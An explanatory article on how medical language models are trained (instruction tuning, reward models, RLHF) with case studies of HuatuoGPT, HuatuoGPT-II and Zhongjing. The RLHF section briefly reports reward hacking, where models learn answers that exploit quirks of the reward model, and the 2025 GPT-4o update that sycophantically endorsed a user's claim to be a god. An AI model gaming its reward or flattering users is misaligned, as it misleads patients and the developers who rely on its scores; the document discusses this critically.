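# Instruction tuning and preference alignment in medical language models

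## How a general language model is turned into a medical one

A medical language model is a general language model trained further on medical text, medical questions and answers, or consultations between doctors and patients. People use such models to answer patients' questions, summarise health records, draft clinical notes and support diagnosis. Developers usually start from a model that already handles language well and train it in several more stages. Researchers use the term "domain adaptation" for training that specialises a model for one field.

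The sequence of training stages comes from general chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described its classic form, which was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Medical developers soon copied it. In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took a Chinese medical model through every stage, from training on medical text to learning from doctors' rankings of its answers.

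### From continuing text to answering questions

The process starts with a base model, which its developers have trained on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. A question about a rash might likewise produce more questions about rashes.

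Some developers next give the model more of the same training on medical text alone. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this continued pretraining. MedFound was trained on a mix of biomedical literature and clinical data, and EHR-R1 on 3.5 million records covering patients over time. This stage adds medical knowledge and vocabulary, but the model still only continues text. The stage is optional, and the survey lists five medical models that went through it and 29 that went through the next one.

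That next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning. Developers assemble an instruction dataset, a collection of requests paired with model answers, and train the model to reproduce each answer token by token. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, write out the loss, the quantity that training drives down. For one example it is

L_SFT = − Σₜ log p(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

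where q is the request, oₜ is the token at position t in the example answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing the request and the answer so far. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their contributions are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, about 5.4 in all. Nearly all of the loss comes from the token that the model thought least likely, so training pushes hardest there. If that token is the name of a drug that the model would never have suggested, SFT is an efficient way to put it in. The formula is the one used to train the base model. What differs is the data, and that developers normally leave the request out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not patients' questions.

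Imitating example answers teaches a model their format, tone and facts, along with habits such as asking a patient how long a fever has lasted. The loss does not measure whether an answer is true or safe, and it treats a token that states a dose the same way as a token in a greeting. The examples show the model what to write but not what to avoid. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained this way may struggle with cases that its examples hardly cover.

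The source of the examples therefore matters a lot. Answers that medical experts write or check are the best available, as Ren and colleagues observe, but they are expensive, and most developers now rely on distilled data, which a stronger language model has written. A model trained on this data picks up the stronger model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested this by inventing a drug, AHA-Medicine, and training a model on answers that called it the most powerful medicine of 2026. After SFT and a further round of reinforcement learning, the model repeated the claim and never earned the higher reward for recognising that the drug was fictitious. The test clearly shows that a model trained to copy answers can repeat a confident falsehood, but it carries limited weight as a comparison of methods because it used a single question and comes from a paper that argues for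 doing without SFT.

### From a ranking to a reward

Preference training makes use of the fact that saying which of two answers is better takes less effort than writing a perfect one. A person reads several answers to the same request and ranks them. When a language model does the ranking instead, researchers call this AI feedback. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so a labeler produces six pairs by ranking four answers and 36 by ranking nine.

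The pairs serve to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces a single number for a request and an answer instead of a next token. The training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices: the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one pair is

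L = − log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer that the judge preferred and 0.4 to the other. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would more strongly raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other.

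The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A high reward therefore shows only that an answer is preferred to the alternatives, and the top-ranked answer will still be medically wrong if all four answers in the ranking are.

A reward model is also limited by the people whose preferences it is trained on. In the InstructGPT work, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the language model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers.

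### Training against the reward, with a brake

In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With human judgements behind the reward model, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

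Here π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of this stage, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, the training program samples answers from π, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, and averages the results. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

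For example, if β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1.2 that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start receives a penalty of 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, which leaves 0.74. An answer with a reward of 0.8 whose probability has not changed receives no penalty, so it scores higher.

The penalty for drift is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning readily finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert describes models that drifted into long, confident answers that scored well but helped nobody, and others that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. In such a run, the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises, levels off and then falls. A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when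 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. That reply would be alarming from any system that people consult about their health. The penalty slows this process, but Lambert thinks no setting of it removes the problem, because the reward remains a learned approximation.

The classic recipe uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each answer, a second network predicts how much reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the answer does better than predicted and lowers it if the answer does worse. A clipping rule limits each round of updates. Once a token has become, say, 20% more probable than it was when the model wrote the answer, PPO stops raising its probability. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in total. Later methods are simpler. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)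 learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the second network's prediction with the average score of several answers to the same request. The reward can also come from other sources, such as a check against a known correct answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one particular request.

The full sequence had a large effect on how well models answered general requests. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Of the medical models in the survey by Ren and colleagues, 20 underwent some form of reinforcement learning or preference training, most of them after SFT.

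### Why medicine is a hard case for preference training

InstructGPT needed about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and rankings for 33,000 requests. Lambert puts the data budget for this sort of work at between $100,000 and $1 million, more than open research groups could afford in 2023. Doctors' hours cost more than contractors' hours, so developers ration them. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which presents a medical model that also handles images, sends a training sample to human annotators only if several models disagree substantially about it or leave a key medical conclusion uncertain. This saves a lot of money, but an error that all the models share can pass without any doctor seeing it.

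*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a stated criterion, and found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Little of this came from some doctors being stricter than others, since the identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to the individual case. Doctors agreed on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Even missing context explained only around 3% of the total variation,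 so better-written cases would reduce disagreement only somewhat.

This especially complicates preference training. After SFT, a model's answers are mostly passable, so a large share of its preference pairs are probably borderline cases, on which doctors' choices are least consistent.

Agreement between raters varies widely across other studies. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians who scored accuracy agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, the figure for single ratings by five clinicians was 0.109. The rare-disease answers ranged from very good to poor, whereas the clinicians in the other study rated nearly everything favourably, and raters find it much harder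 to agree on small differences than on large ones. Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared doctors' and a chatbot's advice on 70 questions about medicines. They were almost unanimous that the doctors' answers were better (agreement of 0.943 on a similar scale) but far less consistent about which answers contained factual errors (0.486). A preference label records which answer is judged better, so it can be perfectly reliable and still carry little information about where the mistakes are.

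Patients are less able to notice mistakes. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from an online health service and asked four physicians to evaluate the answers. Based on the physicians' evaluations, 44% of the answers fell into a low-accuracy group. Across the experiments, 300 lay participants then read a selection of the answers alongside answers by doctors. They guessed the source correctly about half the time, which is chance. They rated even the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would act on them. The 44% is out of date because the language model was an old one, but a newer model does not make readers better at noticing errors. A reward model trained on the approval of such readers would learn to give high scores to fluent,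 satisfying errors.

Preference training raises the question of whose approval should count. A patient wants a clear and kind answer, a doctor looks for warning signs that were missed, and an examiner wants the correct option. These wishes often coincide. In the study of connective tissue diseases, patients and physicians both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first most often and Google Search last. But the two groups can agree on the best system and still disagree about individual answers, which are what preference training compares.

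### How far the training carries

A developer can train a model on only some requests, from some patients, in some languages. Generalisation is the extent to which the trained behaviour holds on inputs unlike the training data. In medicine, those inputs may involve a new kind of request, a different group of patients or another language.

The smallest step beyond the training data is a new question of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly on such questions, using requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers who had not helped produce the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as labelers who had.

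Other tasks and specialties are further from the training data. A model trained on short consultations about skin complaints may be given a cardiology referral, and one trained on exam questions may be given a hospital record. Results from Ouyang and colleagues suggest that such mismatches can hurt performance. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on large public collections of language tasks, weighted towards classification and questions with a definite answer. Labelers then compared the resulting models with InstructGPT on real customers' requests, most of which asked for open-ended writing, and preferred InstructGPT nearly four times out of five. Medical exams differ from medical work in much the same way, and Ren and colleagues report a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on clinical decisions drawn from hospital data.

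The training method may affect how well a model handles such a shift. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models were trained to navigate city streets using compass directions and then tested using left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Those models were trained repeatedly on one narrow task, whereas medical instruction datasets are far more varied, so a drop that large is unlikely in a medical model.

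A change of language or health system alters facts as well as words, such as which drugs a clinic stocks, which tests it can run and which guideline applies. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though over 96% of its training data was in English. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* provides a medical example from Kenya, where five language models, including OpenAI's o3, had an estimated probability above 0.9 of a high rating in every domain. Local clinicians did much worse, with only an 11% chance of a high rating for not omitting critical information. The models' mostly Western training text was evidently no great obstacle on these cases. However, these were written cases that already included the relevant facts.

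Live patients leave out facts, misdescribe symptoms, misread the model's reply, and then act on it. The result depends as much on the patient as on the model. A test that supplies a complete question and scores the text of the answer does not measure how patients ask questions or what they do with the answers.

Medical training can also change how a model handles requests that have nothing to do with health. InstructGPT's scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests fell during RLHF, and its developers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in. Lambert also reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that the amount a model forgets correlates closely with its KL drift from the starting model (R² = 0.96), even when they measured the drift only on requests from the new task. If that holds for medical training, a developer could get an early warning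 of damage elsewhere by measuring drift on medical requests alone. However, the correlation concerns lost accuracy on earlier tasks. A model can keep its accuracy and still become quicker to refuse a request or agree with a user, so developers need to test for those behaviours separately.

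## HuatuoGPT: learning from both doctors and ChatGPT

HuatuoGPT is a Chinese medical consultation model that researchers in Shenzhen released in May 2023. They trained it on a mixture of answers from doctors and from ChatGPT, then added reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. The open medical chatbots released in the previous two months used only supervised fine-tuning.

### Chatbots trained on examples alone

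In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on 52,000 general instructions and then on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from the website HealthCareMagic. The medical training took three hours on six GPUs. The survey *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) also lists a smaller training set that ChatGPT generated from a disease database.

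To test the model, Li and colleagues gave it questions from a second consultation site and measured how close its answers were in meaning to the doctors' replies. ChatDoctor scored 0.845 and ChatGPT 0.841. The gap is very small, and the measure does not check whether the advice is right. A model trained on replies from one consultation site will also tend to sound like the doctors on another.

A month later, *HuaTuo* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a Chinese model that later papers call BenTsao. Despite the similar original name, it came from a different group than HuatuoGPT. The group mainly wanted the facts to be correct, so they took entries from a Chinese medical knowledge graph (a database that links diseases, drugs and symptoms) and had an OpenAI model turn them into over 8,000 questions and answers. Knowledge graphs can also be wrong, and one sample entry in the paper lists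 the tuberculosis drug isoniazid among the ingredients of the diabetes drug metformin.

Five annotators with medical backgrounds rated the answers from 1 to 3. BenTsao scored 2.88 for safety and 2.12 for usability. Untuned LLaMA scored slightly higher for safety, at 2.93, but only 1.21 for usability, because it often just rephrased the question.

In *DoctorGLM*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ChatGLM, a Chinese and English chat model with 6 billion parameters, for less than $100. Their data included about 880,000 Chinese questions and answers from five medical departments. A doctor marked sample answers. For a four-year-old with tonsillitis and five days of fever, DoctorGLM recommended an antibiotic and the antiviral drug ribavirin. The doctor objected that treatment depends on whether a virus or a bacterium is responsible, and that ribavirin may affect a child's growth. But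 the doctor also dismissed ChatGPT's more careful reply as too general to help.

Xiong and colleagues also reported that the model sometimes repeated itself, got worse with prolonged training, and produced nothing meaningful after 50,000 iterations. They suspected that the fine-tuning loss, which rewards only the exact words of the example, was too rigid, and that RLHF would do less damage to the model's abilities.

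All three models learned mainly from single questions with single answers. Yang and colleagues, who built Zhongjing, argued that a model trained on such data, much of it distilled, cannot question a patient as a doctor does.

### What doctors and ChatGPT each leave out

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, traced the problem to the source of the examples. In their illustration, a user writes only "I have a stomachache." ChatGPT offers sympathy, lists possible causes and says that a language model cannot diagnose. It then suggests rest, a warm compress and over-the-counter medicines, and tells the user to see a doctor if the pain persists.

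The doctor in the example asks where the pain is, how bad it is and how long it has lasted. The patient reports pain in the lower abdomen since the previous night. After two more questions, the patient reports having vomited and having eaten crayfish beforehand, and the doctor concludes that acute gastroenteritis from food poisoning is likely. Each of the doctor's turns is a line or two long.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that data from ChatGPT and data from doctors complement each other. ChatGPT's answers are full, patient and well organized, but they don't narrow down the diagnosis. Doctors ask questions and diagnose, but they are short of time, and their typed replies are terse and sometimes incoherent. In a preliminary study, a model trained only on real patient-doctor conversations wrote short, poorly presented answers and was poor at following varied instructions.

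The example is an illustration, not a faithful transcript. In the May version, the doctor blames snail noodles, which the patient has not mentioned, and the version published in December replaces the noodles with crayfish. The description of ChatGPT applies only to its default behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues got it to ask questions by instructing it to do so.

### Four kinds of training example

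The supervised fine-tuning data came to about 226,000 medical examples, of which 42% originated with doctors.

| Kind of example | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled instructions | 61,400 | ChatGPT wrote the requests and the answers |
| Doctors' instructions | 69,768 | Doctors answered patients online, and a language model rewrote the answers |
| Distilled conversations | 68,888 | Two copies of ChatGPT played doctor and patient |
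| Real conversations | 25,986 | Doctors and patients talked online, and a language model rewrote the dialogue |

For the distilled instructions, the researchers wrote starting requests by hand, sorted by medical role and use. ChatGPT then produced more requests, 20 at a time, each with a role, an instruction and some specific input. For the answers, they told ChatGPT to reply gently and thoroughly, as an experienced member of that profession, and to ask questions if the patient had not said enough.

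The doctors' instructions came from a public collection of Chinese medical questions and answers. For each question, a language model used the doctor's reply as a reference to write a longer, kinder one, and it was again allowed to ask for more information.

For the distilled conversations, the copy of ChatGPT that played the patient received a real case and an instruction to start with as little detail as possible. The copy that played the doctor did not see the case but did receive the final diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis keeps the conversation on course, but in a real consultation the doctor asks questions to find out what is wrong. A model trained on such dialogues may therefore learn to ask questions that sound right without learning which ones separate one disease from another.

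The real conversations are the smallest group, at about 27% of the total. The language model had to add information to them and remove the doctor's name and hospital, while keeping the diagnosis and the order of the dialogue.

So even the real data was in a language model's wording when HuatuoGPT was trained on it. The doctors contributed mostly the content of their advice and the points at which they asked questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this content as highly accurate, but they took it from public websites, and its quality varies. In their sample, a doctor advises a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure to take metformin, and adds that it prevents cancer and prolongs life.

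### Feedback from a language model

Fine-tuning on a mixture of data from doctors and ChatGPT does not determine which source a model will imitate in a given reply. Zhang and colleagues added a second stage that rewarded answers combining the strengths of both. They used AI feedback because human rankings required too much time and labour.

Zhang and colleagues took real questions and conversations and sampled several answers to each from the fine-tuned model. They gave ChatGPT two answers at a time, along with the conversation so far and the real doctor's reply, which the prompt called the "standard answer". ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, conciseness and similarity to that reply. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, for the published version they had ChatGPT score every pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the consistent verdicts.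 They used the scored pairs to train a reward model built from the fine-tuned model.

The doctor's reply is central to this design because ChatGPT judges answers against it. If the doctor responded to a vague complaint with a question, an answer that also asks a question should score higher because it is closer to that reply. The published version calls the method reinforcement learning from mixed feedback because it combines ChatGPT's judgement with the doctor's reply. However, when the doctor was wrong, the reward favours answers that repeat the mistake.

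The prompt also does not quite match Zhang and colleagues' stated aim of rewarding informative, patient-friendly answers as well as doctor-like ones. It omits informativeness, and its instruction to be concise works against that goal.

The last step was reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a weight of 0.05 on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training ran for 16,000 steps and changed only the last two layers of the network, which saves memory and, like the penalty, limits how far the model can drift. Most of HuatuoGPT's final knowledge therefore came from its base model and the fine-tuning.

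### What the physicians preferred

The May version had 7 billion parameters. Physicians compared its answers with those of other models on 100 single questions from search-engine users and on 50 consultations in which ChatGPT played a patient from a real case. The physicians did not know which model had written each answer.

| HuatuoGPT (7 billion parameters) against | Wins on single questions | Wins in consultations |
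|---|---|---|
| BenTsao | 100% | not tested |
| DoctorGLM | 98% | 86% |
| ChatGPT | 52% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | not tested |

HuatuoGPT's wins over BenTsao and DoctorGLM and its loss to GPT-4 are too large to be chance. With one later exception, its results against ChatGPT could be due to chance. On 100 questions, 52% is compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 62%. The 58% in the consultations is 29 wins out of 50, and if the two models were equally good, HuatuoGPT would do at least this well about one time in six.

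Zhang and colleagues assigned each pair of models to a single physician, so there is no way to tell whether a second physician would have agreed. Agreement is especially uncertain for HuatuoGPT and ChatGPT, whose answers were apparently close in quality.

For the December version, the researchers moved to a base model with 13 billion parameters and added more competitors. This time three doctors could also declare a tie. On single questions, they preferred HuatuoGPT 35 times and ChatGPT 33 times, with 32 ties. HuatuoGPT did better in the consultations, with 27 wins, 8 ties and 15 losses. This is the best evidence that it had an advantage over ChatGPT, and the developers expected one there because a consultation lets a model ask questions.

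The doctors seem to have worked very fast. They earned 200 yuan an hour and 800 yuan in total, so they spent four hours on at least 800 comparisons, an average of at most 18 seconds each. Of these comparisons, 200 were between whole consultations. Even if each doctor earned 800 yuan, the average is under a minute. That is enough time to judge tone and layout, but hardly enough to check a prescription.

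### GPT-4 as a judge

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers. They acknowledge that nobody had yet studied how well GPT-4 agrees with expert doctors. Their results allow a rough comparison, in which GPT-4's ratings were more lenient than the doctors'.

GPT-4 and the doctors differed most clearly when comparing HuatuoGPT with Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a general Chinese chat model from the same family as HuatuoGPT's new base model. This comparison also comes closest to showing what the medical training added. In 100 consultations, GPT-4 preferred HuatuoGPT 75 times and Ziya 22 times. The doctors judged 50 and preferred HuatuoGPT 21 times and Ziya 15 times, with 14 ties. Their votes suggest that the medical training brought a modest gain, much smaller than GPT-4's votes would suggest.

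On single questions, GPT-4 preferred HuatuoGPT's answers to its own 31 times, compared with only 22 times for the doctors, so it was not simply favouring its own style. It may have favoured HuatuoGPT more often than the doctors did partly because its judging instructions described the behaviour HuatuoGPT was trained for, such as a doctor's manner and thorough inquiry into symptoms. HuatuoGPT had also learned from ChatGPT's scores, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 may well favour similar answers because they come from the same company.

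### What each ingredient added

The ablations remove one component at a time. In the published version of the paper, GPT-4 compared each variant with ChatGPT, and the researchers counted a tie as half a win.

| Variant | Single questions | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Full HuatuoGPT | 57.5% | 66% |
| Without AI feedback | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Distilled data only | 47% | 43% |
| Real data only | 38.5% | 64% |

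The evidence for mixing the data is fairly good. In consultations, the model trained only on distilled data did worse than ChatGPT, and the one trained only on doctors' data did much better, a gap of 21 points. On single questions the order was reversed. The model trained on both did about as well as the better of these two models in each setting, as Zhang and colleagues had hoped. However, these are GPT-4's judgments, and they are lenient in the way described above.

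AI feedback has weaker support. It added 7 points on single questions, which could be chance given the sample size, and 1.5 points in consultations, which amounts to one or two cases. Real data alone came within 2 points of the full system in consultations, so the doctors' data seems to account for most of HuatuoGPT's strength there, and reinforcement learning for little.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the model did not ask questions when trained without AI feedback. They suggest that fine-tuning had shifted it towards ChatGPT's habits and that the feedback restored those of the doctors. This would be important because it would mean that a model can be trained on thousands of examples of a behaviour and still not show it until the behaviour is rewarded.

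The evidence is one sample answer per variant. In the May version, a user describes small blisters on the hands and peeling fingers. The answer from the model without the feedback lists eczema or contact dermatitis as likely and gives advice, but includes no questions. The full model's answer includes questions about how long the symptoms have lasted and whether the user has any allergies. It also wrongly attributes the suspected eczema to a viral infection.

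The December version repeats the claim in its text but uses a different example, about diarrhoea after drinking milk. In this example, the variant without AI feedback asks five questions, including the user's age and whether there is vomiting or fever. The variant trained only on doctors' data, which according to the text tends to ask questions, asks none. The new example contradicts the text on both points.

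Perhaps the smaller model needed the feedback and the larger one did not, or perhaps the first answer was a fluke, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The researchers could have settled this by counting how many answers to the 100 test questions contained a question, with and without the feedback, but they report no such count in either version.

### HuatuoGPT-II: one stage in place of two

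In November 2023, members of the same team published *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a successor trained very differently. They aimed to add the medical knowledge that the first model lacked. They tested both models on China's 2023 pharmacist licensing exam, which took place after they had finished collecting training data. The first HuatuoGPT averaged 24.2%, ChatGPT 36.2% and GPT-4 48.1%. Some of the first model's low score may reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format. Even so, doctors had rated its answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, and those ratings did not reveal a gap this wide.

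Chen and colleagues objected that continued pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning changes the kind of data twice, first from general to medical text and then from text to instructions, and that a model forgets some of what it knew each time. Developers also have to tune two sets of training settings.

To solve this, the researchers turned the medical text into instructions as well. They filtered 1.1 terabytes of Chinese and English material down to about 5.25 million documents. For each document, ChatGPT wrote a question in Chinese that the text could answer, then answered it based on the text. The result had the same format as the fine-tuning data, so the model could learn from both in a single run.

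The order still mattered, because they wanted the model to learn the knowledge first and the conversational behaviour later. At each step, the probability of drawing the next example from source i is

P(i) = nᵢ · β^Kᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ · β^Kⱼ

where nᵢ is the number of examples left in that source, Kᵢ is its priority, and β, which they set to 2, controls how much priority counts. Suppose there are 900 rewritten documents with priority 1 and 100 fine-tuning examples with priority 0. The first draw comes from the documents with probability 1,800/1,900, or 95%. Because the documents run down faster, there will be about ten fine-tuning examples left when nine documents remain, and the probability will have fallen to 18/28, or 64%. The mixture thus shifts gradually, with no abrupt break between stages. Performance dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues mixed everything evenly or trained on the sources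 strictly one after another.

The 13-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-II averaged 52.3% on the pharmacist exam. It scored higher than GPT-4 on traditional Chinese medicine (51.6% to 38.8%) but lower on general pharmacy (52.9% to 57.3%). Four licensed physicians compared the 7-billion-parameter version with the first HuatuoGPT on single questions, and preferred the new model 81 times and the old one 8 times. Against GPT-4, the new model won 38 times, tied 38 and lost 24.

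Chen and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same material in the traditional two stages. The one-stage model did better on all six test sets, by 5.3% to 23%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging the stages, because the two-stage model was trained on the original documents, in two languages and many styles, while the one-stage model was trained on Chinese versions that ChatGPT had rewritten in a uniform style. A separate ablation found the rewriting to be crucial, so much of the gain may come from cleaner data.

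HuatuoGPT-II also dropped the two ideas that had defined its predecessor, training on doctors' answers and reinforcement learning. Its medical fine-tuning set paired 142,000 questions from real patients with answers written by GPT-4. Six months earlier, the team had argued that a model needs doctors' answers to behave like a doctor, but physicians rated the new model higher. It also had a stronger base model, far more medical text and a better teacher, which suggests that these mattered more in 2023 than doctors' answers, though it doesn't prove that those answers are useless. Reinforcement learning returned in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) and in HuatuoGPT-3, but with rewards that no longer depended on imitating a doctor's reply.

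## Zhongjing: doctors rank the model's answers

The HuatuoGPT team used ChatGPT as a judge because human rankings took too much time and labour. Three months later, in August 2023, a group at Zhengzhou University presented Zhongjing, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from rankings by doctors and medical postgraduates. The model is named after Zhang Zhongjing, an ancient Chinese physician.

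Yang and colleagues describe Zhongjing as the first Chinese medical model built on LLaMA to go from further pretraining through SFT to RLHF. MedicalGPT, a close rival for that title, had the same starting point and went through the same stages, according to *CMB* (2023), a Chinese medical benchmark.

### The starting model and its medical text

Zhongjing was built on Ziya-LLaMA, the general Chinese chat model that also served as a comparison for HuatuoGPT. According to its model card, *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1*, Ziya-LLaMA had already gone through more pretraining, SFT and RLHF, so it could answer questions and had learned from one set of human preferences before Zhongjing's training began.

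Yang and colleagues first trained Zhongjing on about 1.1 gigabytes of medical text. More than half of this was questions and answers from consultations, and about 29% was hospital material such as health records and clinical reports. Textbooks made up less than 2%. They argue that textbooks teach only the basics and that a doctor also needs experience of real cases. The text included the dialogues they later used for fine-tuning, so the model trained on them in both stages.

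### CMtMedQA: real dialogues, rewritten

The dialogues form a dataset called CMtMedQA, which Yang and colleagues built because earlier Chinese datasets consisted mainly of single questions with single answers. It contains about 70,000 conversations from 14 medical departments, with about 400,000 utterances, or roughly six per conversation.

The conversations started as real exchanges between patients and doctors. The doctors' replies were short and varied in style, and Yang and colleagues expected a model trained on them to write curt, incomplete answers. So they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the replies in a uniform, professional and friendly style, and left the patients' questions unchanged. They also expanded some very brief single exchanges into longer dialogues, which means some of the turns in the dataset never took place.

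To catch medical errors, the Zhongjing team looked up the medical terms in each dialogue in CMeKG, a Chinese medical knowledge graph, and prompted GPT-3.5 to filter out poor dialogues using the graph's entries. This check can catch a drug matched with the wrong disease, but it is much less likely to catch a question that the doctor should have asked and didn't, because a knowledge graph does not record what a particular patient left out. GPT-3.5 was also checking text it had written.

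Suprit's *CMtMedQA* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, offers the dataset as a free 156-megabyte download under a permissive licence. This has let other groups examine it. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *CareBot*, which presents a Chinese and English medical model, tested whether some of the dialogues make better training material than others. They used a language model to compute, for each turn of a dialogue,

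CF = L(turn | history) / L(turn)

where L is the average loss per token, with and without the earlier conversation. If a doctor's reply has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.5 after the earlier turns, CF is 0.75, so the history helps to predict it. A value above 1 suggests that the reply has little to do with what came before, and a very low one suggests that it mostly repeats it. Zhao and colleagues removed dialogues at both extremes. A model trained on the rest wrote equally fluent answers to one trained on a random selection of the same size, but its answers were clearly more relevant, complete and medically proficient. CMtMedQA evidently includes many dialogues that do not hang together well.

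*MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes four medical dialogue collections, including ChatDoctor's, as useful for training but too uneven, and too weakly labelled with correct answers, for controlled tests. CMtMedQA is not one of the four, but the objection applies to it too, because the reference for each turn is a rewritten reply from one doctor and is not backed by a confirmed diagnosis.

### The fine-tuning mixture

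Yang and colleagues combined four kinds of data for SFT:

- **Single-turn medical questions**, about seven for every multi-turn dialogue. Earlier research had suggested that a model needs only a few multi-turn examples to learn to hold a conversation, so they used the more plentiful single questions to widen its coverage.
- **Multi-turn dialogues** from CMtMedQA, to teach the model to follow a conversation and ask the patient questions.
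- **Medical language-processing tasks**, such as recognising symptoms in a text or generating a diagnostic report. These were meant to stop the model from becoming good at dialogue and nothing else.
- **General conversation**, some of it loosely related to medicine, so that the model would not forget how to chat. This part also taught it how to describe itself.

The first version of the paper by Yang and colleagues gave the ratio of single-turn to multi-turn data the other way round. The published ratio is more plausible because the single-turn collection was nearly three times the size of CMtMedQA.

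Yang and colleagues warn against relying too much on distilled data, which they think teaches a model to imitate ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge. They blame such data for the poor results of DoctorGLM, which they describe as similar in size to Zhongjing. But DoctorGLM had less than half as many parameters and a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Zhongjing's own multi-turn replies were also in GPT-3.5's wording, so the two models' training data differed less than the labels "real" and "distilled" suggest.

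### Six annotators and nine criteria

Six annotators, all practising doctors or medical postgraduates, ranked the model's answers to provide human feedback. They judged each turn of a dialogue separately, using nine criteria in a fixed order of priority.

| Priority | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | Correct medical knowledge, and an admission when the model does not know |
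| 2 | Safety | No information or advice that could harm the patient |
| 3 | Ethics | Respect for medical ethics and the patient's choices |
| 4 | Comprehension | A correct understanding of what the patient asks and needs |
| 5 | Clarity | Clear and concise explanations |
| 6 | Initiative | Questions about the patient's condition when they are needed |
| 7 | Coherence | No logical errors or irrelevant material |
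| 8 | Consistency | No contradictions in content or style |
| 9 | Warm tone | A friendly manner, neither cold nor too brief |

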